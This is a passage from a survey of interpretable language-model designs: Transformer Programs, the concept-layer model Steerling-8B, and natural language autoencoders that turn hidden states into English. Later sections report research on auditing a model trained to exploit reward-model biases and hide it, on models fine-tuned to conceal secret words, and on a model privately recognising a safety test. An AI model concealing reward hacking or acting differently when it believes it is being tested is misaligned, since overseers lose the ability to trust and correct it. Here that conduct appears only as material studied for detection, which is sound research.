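The restrictions that make programs readable could be the obstacle, because they allow only a few values per variable and simple tables. An ordinary 16-bit hidden state is also finite, so finiteness alone can't be the obstacle in principle. Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is training, and their experiment with reversing strings supports this.

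A short program can reverse strings of any length. The first head finds the end of the string, an MLP calculates which position to copy from, and the second head copies the token there. On strings of up to 16 tokens with 16 possible symbols, a network trained from a random start got only about 24 percent of tokens right. Friedman and colleagues then started training with the correct attention tables in place and each component reading the correct variables. Two of three runs reached 99.9 percent, and the third reached 80.8 percent. When they randomly initialized only the second head's table, accuracy fell to between 18.5 and 40.3 percent. The network could therefore express the solution, but training failed to find the one missing table.

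Random starts also affect results on other tasks. Lee and colleagues trained five models to count equally frequent symbols, using a larger and more varied set of examples. All five exceeded 99.89 percent accuracy before their choices were made discrete. Afterward, only one scored 100 percent, and the worst scored 32 percent.

Zhang and colleagues report what may be another training failure. A two-layer Discrete Transformer couldn't calculate whether the number of 1s among the last three bits is odd when each MLP read two variables, but it could when each read three. They attribute the failure to the task's three-way interaction. But the first layer could have combined two of the bits and the second layer could have added the third, so the smaller MLPs should have been enough.

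Solutions become harder to express in these models as tasks grow. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct program for ranking symbols by frequency, but it needs a table with roughly N^V entries, where N is the input length and V is the number of symbols. The table has about 260,000 entries for eight positions and six symbols, and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 16 of each. The MLPs in the original design read only two variables, so this program wouldn't fit. More compact programs may exist, but nobody has shown that a trained model of that size could express a perfect solution. The poor results on this task could therefore reflect either the model's limited expressiveness or a failure of training to find a solution.

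Attempts to fix both problems have had mixed results. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed how training sharpens the model's choices and made the attention heads more flexible. Accuracy on the task involving equally frequent symbols rose from 66.8 to 91.8 percent, but Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.4 percent with the original design. Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose from 76.4 to 80.8 percent, but when Lee and colleagues implemented the changes, their average accuracy on that task fell from 81.8 to 65.0 percent. The flexible heads also blend two kinds of attention in continuous proportions, which makes the model somewhat less discrete.

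Searching for programs without gradient descent may avoid the training problem. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) make random changes to a program written in a small language of counting rules, keeping mostly those that help. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The tasks were mostly simple yes-or-no decisions about strings, so the result doesn't show that random search would succeed where Transformer Programs fail.

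Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead train small transformers in the usual way and simplify them afterwards. They rewrite the network as a huge program, remove everything that hardly affects its output, and accept the result if it reproduces the network's entire output on at least 90 percent of inputs. The method cut one program, for finding the most common symbol in a string, from 16 million lines to three. Where models could handle longer inputs than they were trained on, it worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for models that couldn't handle longer inputs.

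So ordinary training can find short algorithms, at least on small tasks, and forcing a network to become discrete during training may make them harder to find. But the variables in Huang and colleagues' programs can hold fractions, such as each symbol's share of the input so far. A 90 percent match is also a much weaker guarantee than exact conversion.

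## Language models with a layer of named concepts

In codebook models and Transformer Programs, training produces discrete values that people then try to interpret. The builders of a concept bottleneck model instead choose a list of named concepts before training and label every training example with the ones it contains. One part of the network learns to predict the concepts from the input, and another computes the answer from those predictions alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 for classification.

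Suppose a model that classifies movie reviews has two concepts, "praises the acting" with a weight of 2 and "complains about the length" with a weight of −1. If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for a review, the review's score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. A person can see what produced the score. If the review doesn't complain about the length, the person can change 0.4 to 0, which raises the score to 1.8.

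### Too few names for the next word

A model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative chooses between two labels, but a language model may have to choose among 100,000 tokens. After "The capital of France is", the concepts "geography" and "capital cities" narrow the choice but don't distinguish Paris from Rome. To always identify the right word, a list of concepts would have to cover a huge number of facts, phrasings and points of grammar.

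Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, measured how much such a restriction lowers accuracy on a narrow task. They removed one verb from each sentence and had Alibaba's Qwen2-7B choose the missing verb from its whole vocabulary using only 768 learned concept values. The model was right 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent without the restriction. It did about as well as the unrestricted model on auxiliaries such as "been", but got only 38.8 percent of other verbs right, compared with 43.4 percent. For the gap in "we do not want to … hateful", its top prediction was "be", but the original word was "sound". The concept values apparently preserved grammar better than word choice.

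Training could also give these concepts any meaning that helped, so a fixed list of 768 named concepts would probably do worse. Language models with named concepts therefore usually pass other information through as well.

### Steerling's three-part hidden state

The largest attempt so far comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a model that rebuilds its last hidden state from named concepts and unnamed ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presented the finished model, Steerling-8B, in which the sum has a third term:

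h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A small network uses the transformer's last hidden state, h, to assign a probability to each of about 33,700 known concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by the concepts' probabilities. The model computes û in the same way from about 100,000 unknown concepts, whose meanings it learns during training. The remainder, ε, is what is left of h after subtracting k̂ and û. The final version uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

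The last step of a transformer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. In a toy example with the hidden state (0.8, 0.3), a known concept "sport" with the vector (1, 0) and a probability of 0.5 contributes (0.5, 0). An unknown concept with the vector (1, 1) and a probability of 0.2 contributes (0.2, 0.2), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.1). If the final matrix has the row (2, 1) for the token "goal", then "sport" adds 1.0 to that token's score, the unknown concept adds 0.6 and the remainder adds 0.3. The total is 1.9, the same score the original hidden state gives.

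The totals always match, because ε makes up any difference. After training, the final matrix therefore receives the full hidden state h, and the concept layer only divides it into parts. This constrains the model much less than Koh and colleagues' bottleneck, where the answer depends only on the named concepts.

Guide Labs considered dropping ε, but in tests on models with about a billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found that this reduced capability too much, even with all the unknown concepts available. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 design, which had no ε and which Ismail and colleagues reported almost matched the accuracy of ordinary models on five benchmarks. One possible reason for the difference is that Steerling saves memory by confining û to 256 dimensions, which would leave more for ε to represent.

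### Training the concept layer

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It is trained to predict tokens hidden at random places in a text, and it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 tokens. Its main training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, and three other losses shape the concept layer.

The concept loss compares the probabilities with labels. A label applies to a whole passage, typically of about 150 tokens, so the model first calculates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in it:

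P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's probabilities at the hidden tokens. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.75. The loss is low when P is close to 1 for a concept on the passage's list and close to 0 for any other.

The reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts, which leaves less for ε. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat information in the known ones.

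No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs made its own with a system called Atlas. A language model from the company Mistral read 44 million passages and gave them about 500 million short tags. K-means grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates to reach the final list. A smaller model then learned to apply the list and labelled 11 billion passages.

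The names therefore existed before Steerling, but people wrote hardly any of them. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well different names fit, from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. So the names are reasonable, at least in this small sample, but applying them to passages works less well. A language model rated the labels' relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is barely present.

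It is also unclear how well Steerling learned these labels. Its concept loss is 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the sample used to check the labelling, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, would score about 0.0023. For their earlier models, Ismail and colleagues used a more informative measure, how reliably the probabilities rank passages with a concept above those without it. This measure stayed level as the models grew.

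### What the concepts account for and what they cost

Guide Labs ran all of these tests on its own models. To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the three contributions to a token's score and calculate the share that comes from k̂ and û. In the toy example, that share is 1.6 out of 1.9, or 84 percent. For Steerling, it averaged 87.6 percent, with the other 12.4 percent coming from ε.

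That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can read. The unnamed ones could supply most of it. Ignoring signs can also make ε look less important than it is. If the concepts contribute +3 and −2 and ε contributes +1, the concepts get 83 percent of the credit, but removing ε would halve the total score, from 2 to 1.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling scores between older and newer open models of similar size. The table shows accuracy in percent before instruction training. The average covers seven tests, including the two shown.

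| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other models used two to 16 times as much computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concept layer lowers performance. LLaDA is the closest match in design, since it is also a diffusion model, but it too had more training. Guide Labs also traced part of Steerling's weakness in general knowledge to hiding too many tokens late in training, which is unrelated to concepts.

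Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models on the same data with and without the concept layer, which allows a fairer comparison. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the list of concepts makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4 percent in Steerling. The trend they fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72, which means perplexity was about 12 percent higher than predicted. A small drop in performance is also less surprising for a layer that passes on the whole hidden state.

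### Editing a named concept

Changing a concept's probability changes the scores by an exactly predictable amount if the other parts stay fixed. In the toy example, raising "sport" from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.4 to the score of "goal". This doesn't show whether the model would then write sensibly about sport.

To test this, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers while the model wrote 128 tokens. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the writing was, each on a scale from 0 to 2. They compared adding the vector with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, using 72 randomly chosen concepts.

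| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Added vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Added vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Having a layer of named concepts evidently didn't make the model easy to control. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the vectors for them. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond, by adding concept vectors and rewarding it for giving those concepts high probabilities and favouring words typical of them. Even after this training, editing the concepts scored about the same overall as prompting the earlier version.

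When Guide Labs tried to suppress the concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The company's solution is to reduce only the scores of words whose scores the concept raises.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

A concept's probability, like a feature's strength, can carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's effect on the output would still be calculated correctly, but its name would be misleading.

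A concept layer for a small sentence encoder shows how much leakage is possible. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) added this layer to a six-layer transformer that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers. They searched Wikipedia's category system, an ontology that arranges topics from general to specific, for 100 concepts that best separated the texts in a dataset. They then used the unmodified early layers to turn each category name into a vector. The concept layer sits between the fifth and sixth layers and measures how similar a hidden state is to each of these vectors. It then rebuilds the hidden state from those 100 similarities alone. They retrained the last layer to work with the rebuilt states.

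This is close to a strict bottleneck, yet accuracy barely changed. With newly trained classifiers on top, accuracy was 91.9 percent on news topics, 90.8 percent on Yelp business reviews, and 98.3 percent on Wikipedia articles, compared with 91.6, 90.8 and 98.3 percent for the original model. With the original model's classifiers, accuracy fell slightly, to 90.9, 89.5 and 98.1 percent.

The Yelp task is to tell whether a review is positive or negative, but the 100 concepts chosen for it include "Potato museums", "Dairy dishes", "Nightclubs" and "Veto". None of them names a good or bad experience, so the model must encode sentiment in the exact values of unrelated concepts.

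Rebuilding a hidden state from its similarities to 100 vectors projects it onto the space those vectors span. Any other 100 vectors spanning the same space would give the same result, whatever their names. Bidusa and Markovitch argue that the similarity values are interpretable because they measure similarity in a space the original model learned. That may be true of each value separately, but the last layer can use combinations of them that no name describes.

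Leakage also makes edits harder to interpret. Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the value of "Economy" so that a classifier would ignore complaints about prices, and they show three reviews that changed from negative to positive as intended. These examples don't show how often the edit also changed reviews unrelated to prices.

Ranjbar and colleagues' gated concept adapters have a similar weakness, although the concepts get their names only after training. Small added networks convert the hidden states at several layers into concept values, and learned gates suppress the irrelevant ones. The classifier receives only these values. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of ordinary fine-tuning. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer and froze it before adding the adapters.

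| Task | Measure | Ordinary | With adapters | Adapters added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| Four news topics | Accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Toxic comments | F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 | – |

The classifiers rely on the concepts. In the emotion task, removing the ten concepts that most supported an emotion lowered its probability by 28 points on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.1 points. The names are less reliable. Language models checked 300 of them against the texts that activated the concepts and fully accepted 65 percent. They rejected "Politics" for a concept that responded mostly to sports news and injuries. Ranjbar and colleagues accept this and treat the names as aids to inspection. Their extra losses discourage concepts from duplicating each other or being active at once, but a concept that avoids both problems can still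 represent more than its name suggests.

Guide Labs addresses leakage more directly. Early in training, Steerling's final step used the vectors of the labelled concepts instead of the model's own probabilities. A label is either present or absent, so its value can't hold extra information. Guide Labs cut the share of these substitutions from 100 percent to 50 during the main training and then to zero, because the model has no labels when people use it. From then on, training the model to predict better could again push extra information into the probabilities, and only the concept loss worked against this.

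If each probability carries 5 usable bits, the exact values of four concepts could in principle identify one token out of 100,000. Researchers could test directly how much Steerling relies on these exact values by rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1, as with the on-off features discussed earlier, and measuring how much its predictions worsen.

### Information that bypasses the names

Steerling can carry extra information in two side channels, û and ε, without encoding it in the named concepts. Guide Labs' main defence is that it keeps the two channels separate and measures them. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable, only that it shows how much of each prediction its concepts leave unexplained. During training, they randomly set parts of ε to zero, at a rate of 10 percent and later 30 percent, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

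These measures limit ε more than û. The independence loss only detects linear correlation, so û can still encode information about a named concept nonlinearly. It also allows û to carry any amount of information that has no name. Ismail and colleagues trained probes to detect the labelled concepts and found that the probes worked better on the named part of the state than on the rest. This is good evidence that the named part specialises in the labels, but it doesn't show how much the model's next-word prediction depends on that part. Measuring the prediction loss with both û and ε deleted would show that.

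Even a perfect score on that test would apply only to the model's last step. Steerling's concept layer comes after the final transformer block, so all the attention and MLP computation before it uses ordinary hidden states. The gated adapters also read from the transformer without changing the hidden states its layers pass to each other.

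## Plain English as the intermediate state

Steerling needed unnamed concepts in addition to its long list of named ones. In ordinary English, concepts already have names. English text is also a discrete code, because it is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry up to about 8,300 bits, compared with 91 for eight codes from one of Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks. Fluent English uses only part of that capacity, but a paragraph can express relations and degrees that a list of features leaves out.

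In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents an autoencoder whose middle stage is English. They trained one language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone.

### Training a writer and a reader

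The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, which stays frozen. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its embedding with the hidden state, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the hidden state, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset then turn its hidden state at the last token into the rebuilt vector ĥ.

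Training minimises the squared distance between ĥ and the original h, which the researchers first scale to length 1. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing a word blocks the gradient, just as choosing a code does. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

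Nothing in this objective requires readable text. A copy of the model was never trained on late hidden states in place of words, so at first it produces nonsense. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, summarise the features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer first learns to write these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the summaries. A penalty during reinforcement learning then keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned. The descriptions thus begin as one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

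The researchers measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds hidden states by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean hidden state and 1 is perfect. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and full training brought the autoencoders for three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Across models, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better descriptions. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller models, but it did best in four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find.

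### Changing a planned rhyme

Descriptions can be informative without affecting anything the model does. To test for an effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already contained that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ, to the real hidden state at the line break:

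h′ = h + α ‖h‖ (Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖)

Once the strength α reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent.

Adding a difference leaves the original hidden state in place, along with everything the description missed. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the original vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text, scaled to the same length. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be rebuilt imperfectly. Later layers can also use the unchanged hidden states of "carrot" and "grab it".

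So a rebuilt vector can substitute for a hidden state in at least one case. Both tests replaced one state and looked at one rhyme, which is much weaker evidence than running a model on ordinary text with rebuilt vectors in place and measuring its loss. Vectors that score 0.6 to 0.8 could still raise that loss considerably.

The rhyme edit could also have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers were then more common than with a random vector, although the edit didn't include a preference for odd numbers. However, the model's original tendency to give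 even answers depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and it didn't appear to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

### An auditing game

Anthropic uses these autoencoders to look for hidden problems in its models. To test this use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

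An AI agent then investigated the model and, to win, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, not just notice the chocolate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, agents with access to the descriptions won 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the descriptions won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most audits failed even with the descriptions. Success also depended on choosing the right layer. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model often included individual biases but not their connection to reward models.

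The incriminating words may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the hidden state. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than a hidden state encodes. This may not matter to an auditor, but a description that draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge is weaker evidence that text can stand in for the hidden state.

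### Invented details

Anthropic calls false statements the method's most important limitation. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The share of false claims is substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

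A second reward, for accuracy, can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 rounds. For another 50 rounds, they also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

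With such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement of a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The version with the extra reward throughout training gave only a "likely university setting".

It is also impractical to use the verbalizer to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the hidden states of many tokens and describing the average. This helped with signals that last for many tokens, such as those that accompany a fabricated answer, but diluted signals that appear at only one token.

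### What good rebuilding proves

Even a description that leads to excellent rebuilding may mislead a person who reads it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a description for how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.
2. The reconstructor learns together with the verbalizer, so it can adapt to any consistent use of words.
3. A description that uses words in unusual senses can therefore score as well as one that uses them normally.
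4. So a high score shows that the text carries information about the hidden state, but not that it does so through its ordinary meaning.

Denamganaï (2026) proves the third step in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "rabbit" and "senator" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds anything. Every score stays the same, but a person now reads "senator" where the description should say "rabbit".

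The proof concerns what the score can rule out. In practice, the warm start and the penalty on drifting from it make such an exchange unlikely, but they can also preserve bad descriptions. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder whose warm start trained it to make implausible claims. It rebuilt hidden states nearly as well as the standard version, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were judged plausible.

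Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by altering finished descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. The information therefore isn't mainly in the exact wording or order. But a code that gave whole concepts unusual meanings could still work after paraphrasing. Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions lowered the score much more. The researchers expected this because the rewriting removes information. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so some false claims apparently help the reconstructor.

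### Quoting the text

A description can also help the reconstructor by quoting the input text. Because the reconstructor consists of the model's earlier layers, it can partly recompute a hidden state by processing the words that produced it. Quoted words keep their ordinary meaning, but the reader learns only what was in the text, not what the model did with it.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this in a variant whose verbalizer receives the hidden states of 12 consecutive tokens, although the reconstructor has to rebuild only the last one. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of text alone. It explained 0.64 of the variance, while the 12-token variant with its descriptions reached about 0.8.

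Recent words alone can therefore achieve four fifths of this variant's score. A score of 0.64 would also fall within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for Claude, although the models and data are different. These comparisons don't prove that the variant's score came from its quotations, since the quoted words need not be the last 12. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the quoting a major problem at present, because the variant did about as well as the standard version on most of their tests and better at dating old books. Those results are good evidence that quotations hadn't displaced other useful content, but weaker evidence about how much of the rebuilding depended on that content.

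Their training curves show more directly that descriptions can become less useful while rebuilding improves. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the techniques behind answers to mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces some useful information with information that helps more with rebuilding.

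### What an outside reader can recover

Researchers can test the fourth step of the objection by giving the descriptions to readers that never trained with the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing asked the ordinary Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or a book's historical period. They gave it either the text or only descriptions of hidden states from that text, and tried 32 ways of asking. Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. The descriptions must therefore convey a lot through their ordinary meaning, though the verbalizer may have learned some of these inferences from the stronger model that wrote its warm-start summaries.

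Denamganaï set a harder task, using about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Different readers had to rank the true account above the false ones. Denamganaï scored them on a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

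A language model that read the whole conversation scored 92 to 100 percent. With only the autoencoder's description, it scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The descriptions were much more useful for matching an account to its conversation, with scores of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. They conveyed the subject but often not the details needed to tell a true account from a similar false one.

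A private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor doesn't seem to explain the missing details. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another autoencoder, never trained with this verbalizer, compared the accounts with the descriptions just as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor did. For Gemma, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better when the accounts kept their original wording, so that pair probably had some private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also compares a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to an independent one, and judges descriptions claim by claim.

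One hidden state needn't contain every detail of a conversation, so the result for the full conversation is an upper limit, not a fair target. Another of Denamganaï's tests avoids this problem. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and runs without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence from the hidden state, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that their autoencoders also made little progress on a similar test after the first 100 rounds, and suggest that hidden states may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models tested.

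### Arithmetic with hidden states

If a description uses words in their ordinary senses, it should change in a predictable way when the hidden state changes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", the calculation is

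h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

The verbalizer then describes the result. With hidden states taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions contained the expected fourth word, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. The third word alone might sometimes suggest the fourth, as "woman" might suggest "queen". But even in analogies where descriptions of the third word never contained the fourth, descriptions of the combined vector did 77 to 82 percent of the time.

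The verbalizers had trained only on ordinary hidden states, never on such combinations, and the researchers found the answers by searching for the plain word. This is strong evidence against a private code for single words, but analogies don't test claims about a model's plans or reasons.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also described differences between models. For models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's at the same token. For most of these models, some descriptions of the difference contained the secret word, often at tokens before the user's question. Further training on such differences raised the rate for new secret words from 9 to 36 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6 to 10 percent in Gemma-3-12B.

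The method did less well with three models trained to give harmful advice, where the hidden change was a general tendency. An AI agent using the descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying the change. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80, and the best existing method for comparing models averaged 3.55.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

A description can use every word in its normal sense and still be wrong about what a hidden state does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a state that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The added claim is meant to explain the state's role, but if it is false,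 it affects the reconstruction score only through how much its wording changes the rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld apply this argument to an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the score rewards closeness rather than truth, and that true claims are the closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

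Anthropic's researchers don't treat the rebuilding score as proof either. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Russian came up in the descriptions long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, a useful finding they could verify whatever the score.

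Šekrst and Geld accept this reply for ordinary behaviour, but point out that the outside check is often missing where auditors need it most. In one safety test of destructive coding, descriptions for 16 percent of Opus 4.6's transcripts contained signs that the model had recognised the test, but its written output never contained such signs. For ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs generally became rarer when they made tests more realistic, and changed as expected when they steered the model. These checks support the view that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but that state could represent artificial formatting instead of a belief about being tested.

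Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers list identifying and explanatory claims separately, and test a sample of the explanations by intervention. One could edit an explanation, steer the model with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two versions, and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This is essentially the rhyme experiment. Even a successful test may not show what the state represented. After the change from "rewarded" to "penalized", we would expect odd answers to become more common whether the state represented a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

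Anthropic increasingly needs tools that translate hidden states into text. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

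## Quantities that models represent continuously

An English description of how full a line of text is, such as "nearly full" or a character count, has limited precision, as does any finite list of codes. How much this matters depends on how many codes a quantity needs and whether the model uses the values in between.

### How many codes a quantity needs

Suppose a quantity varies between 0 and 1, and a code has to represent its value to within ε. Each code covers an interval of length 2ε, so about 1/(2ε) codes are enough. For ε = 0.05, this is ten codes, placed at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on.

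A hidden state usually contains several quantities. If d of them vary independently and a single code has to specify them all, the codebook needs one code for every combination, or (1/(2ε))^d in total. At 10 codes per quantity, three quantities take 1,000 codes. If each quantity has its own codebook, 30 codes are enough. The choice carries about 10 bits either way, but a person has far fewer codes to name with separate codebooks.

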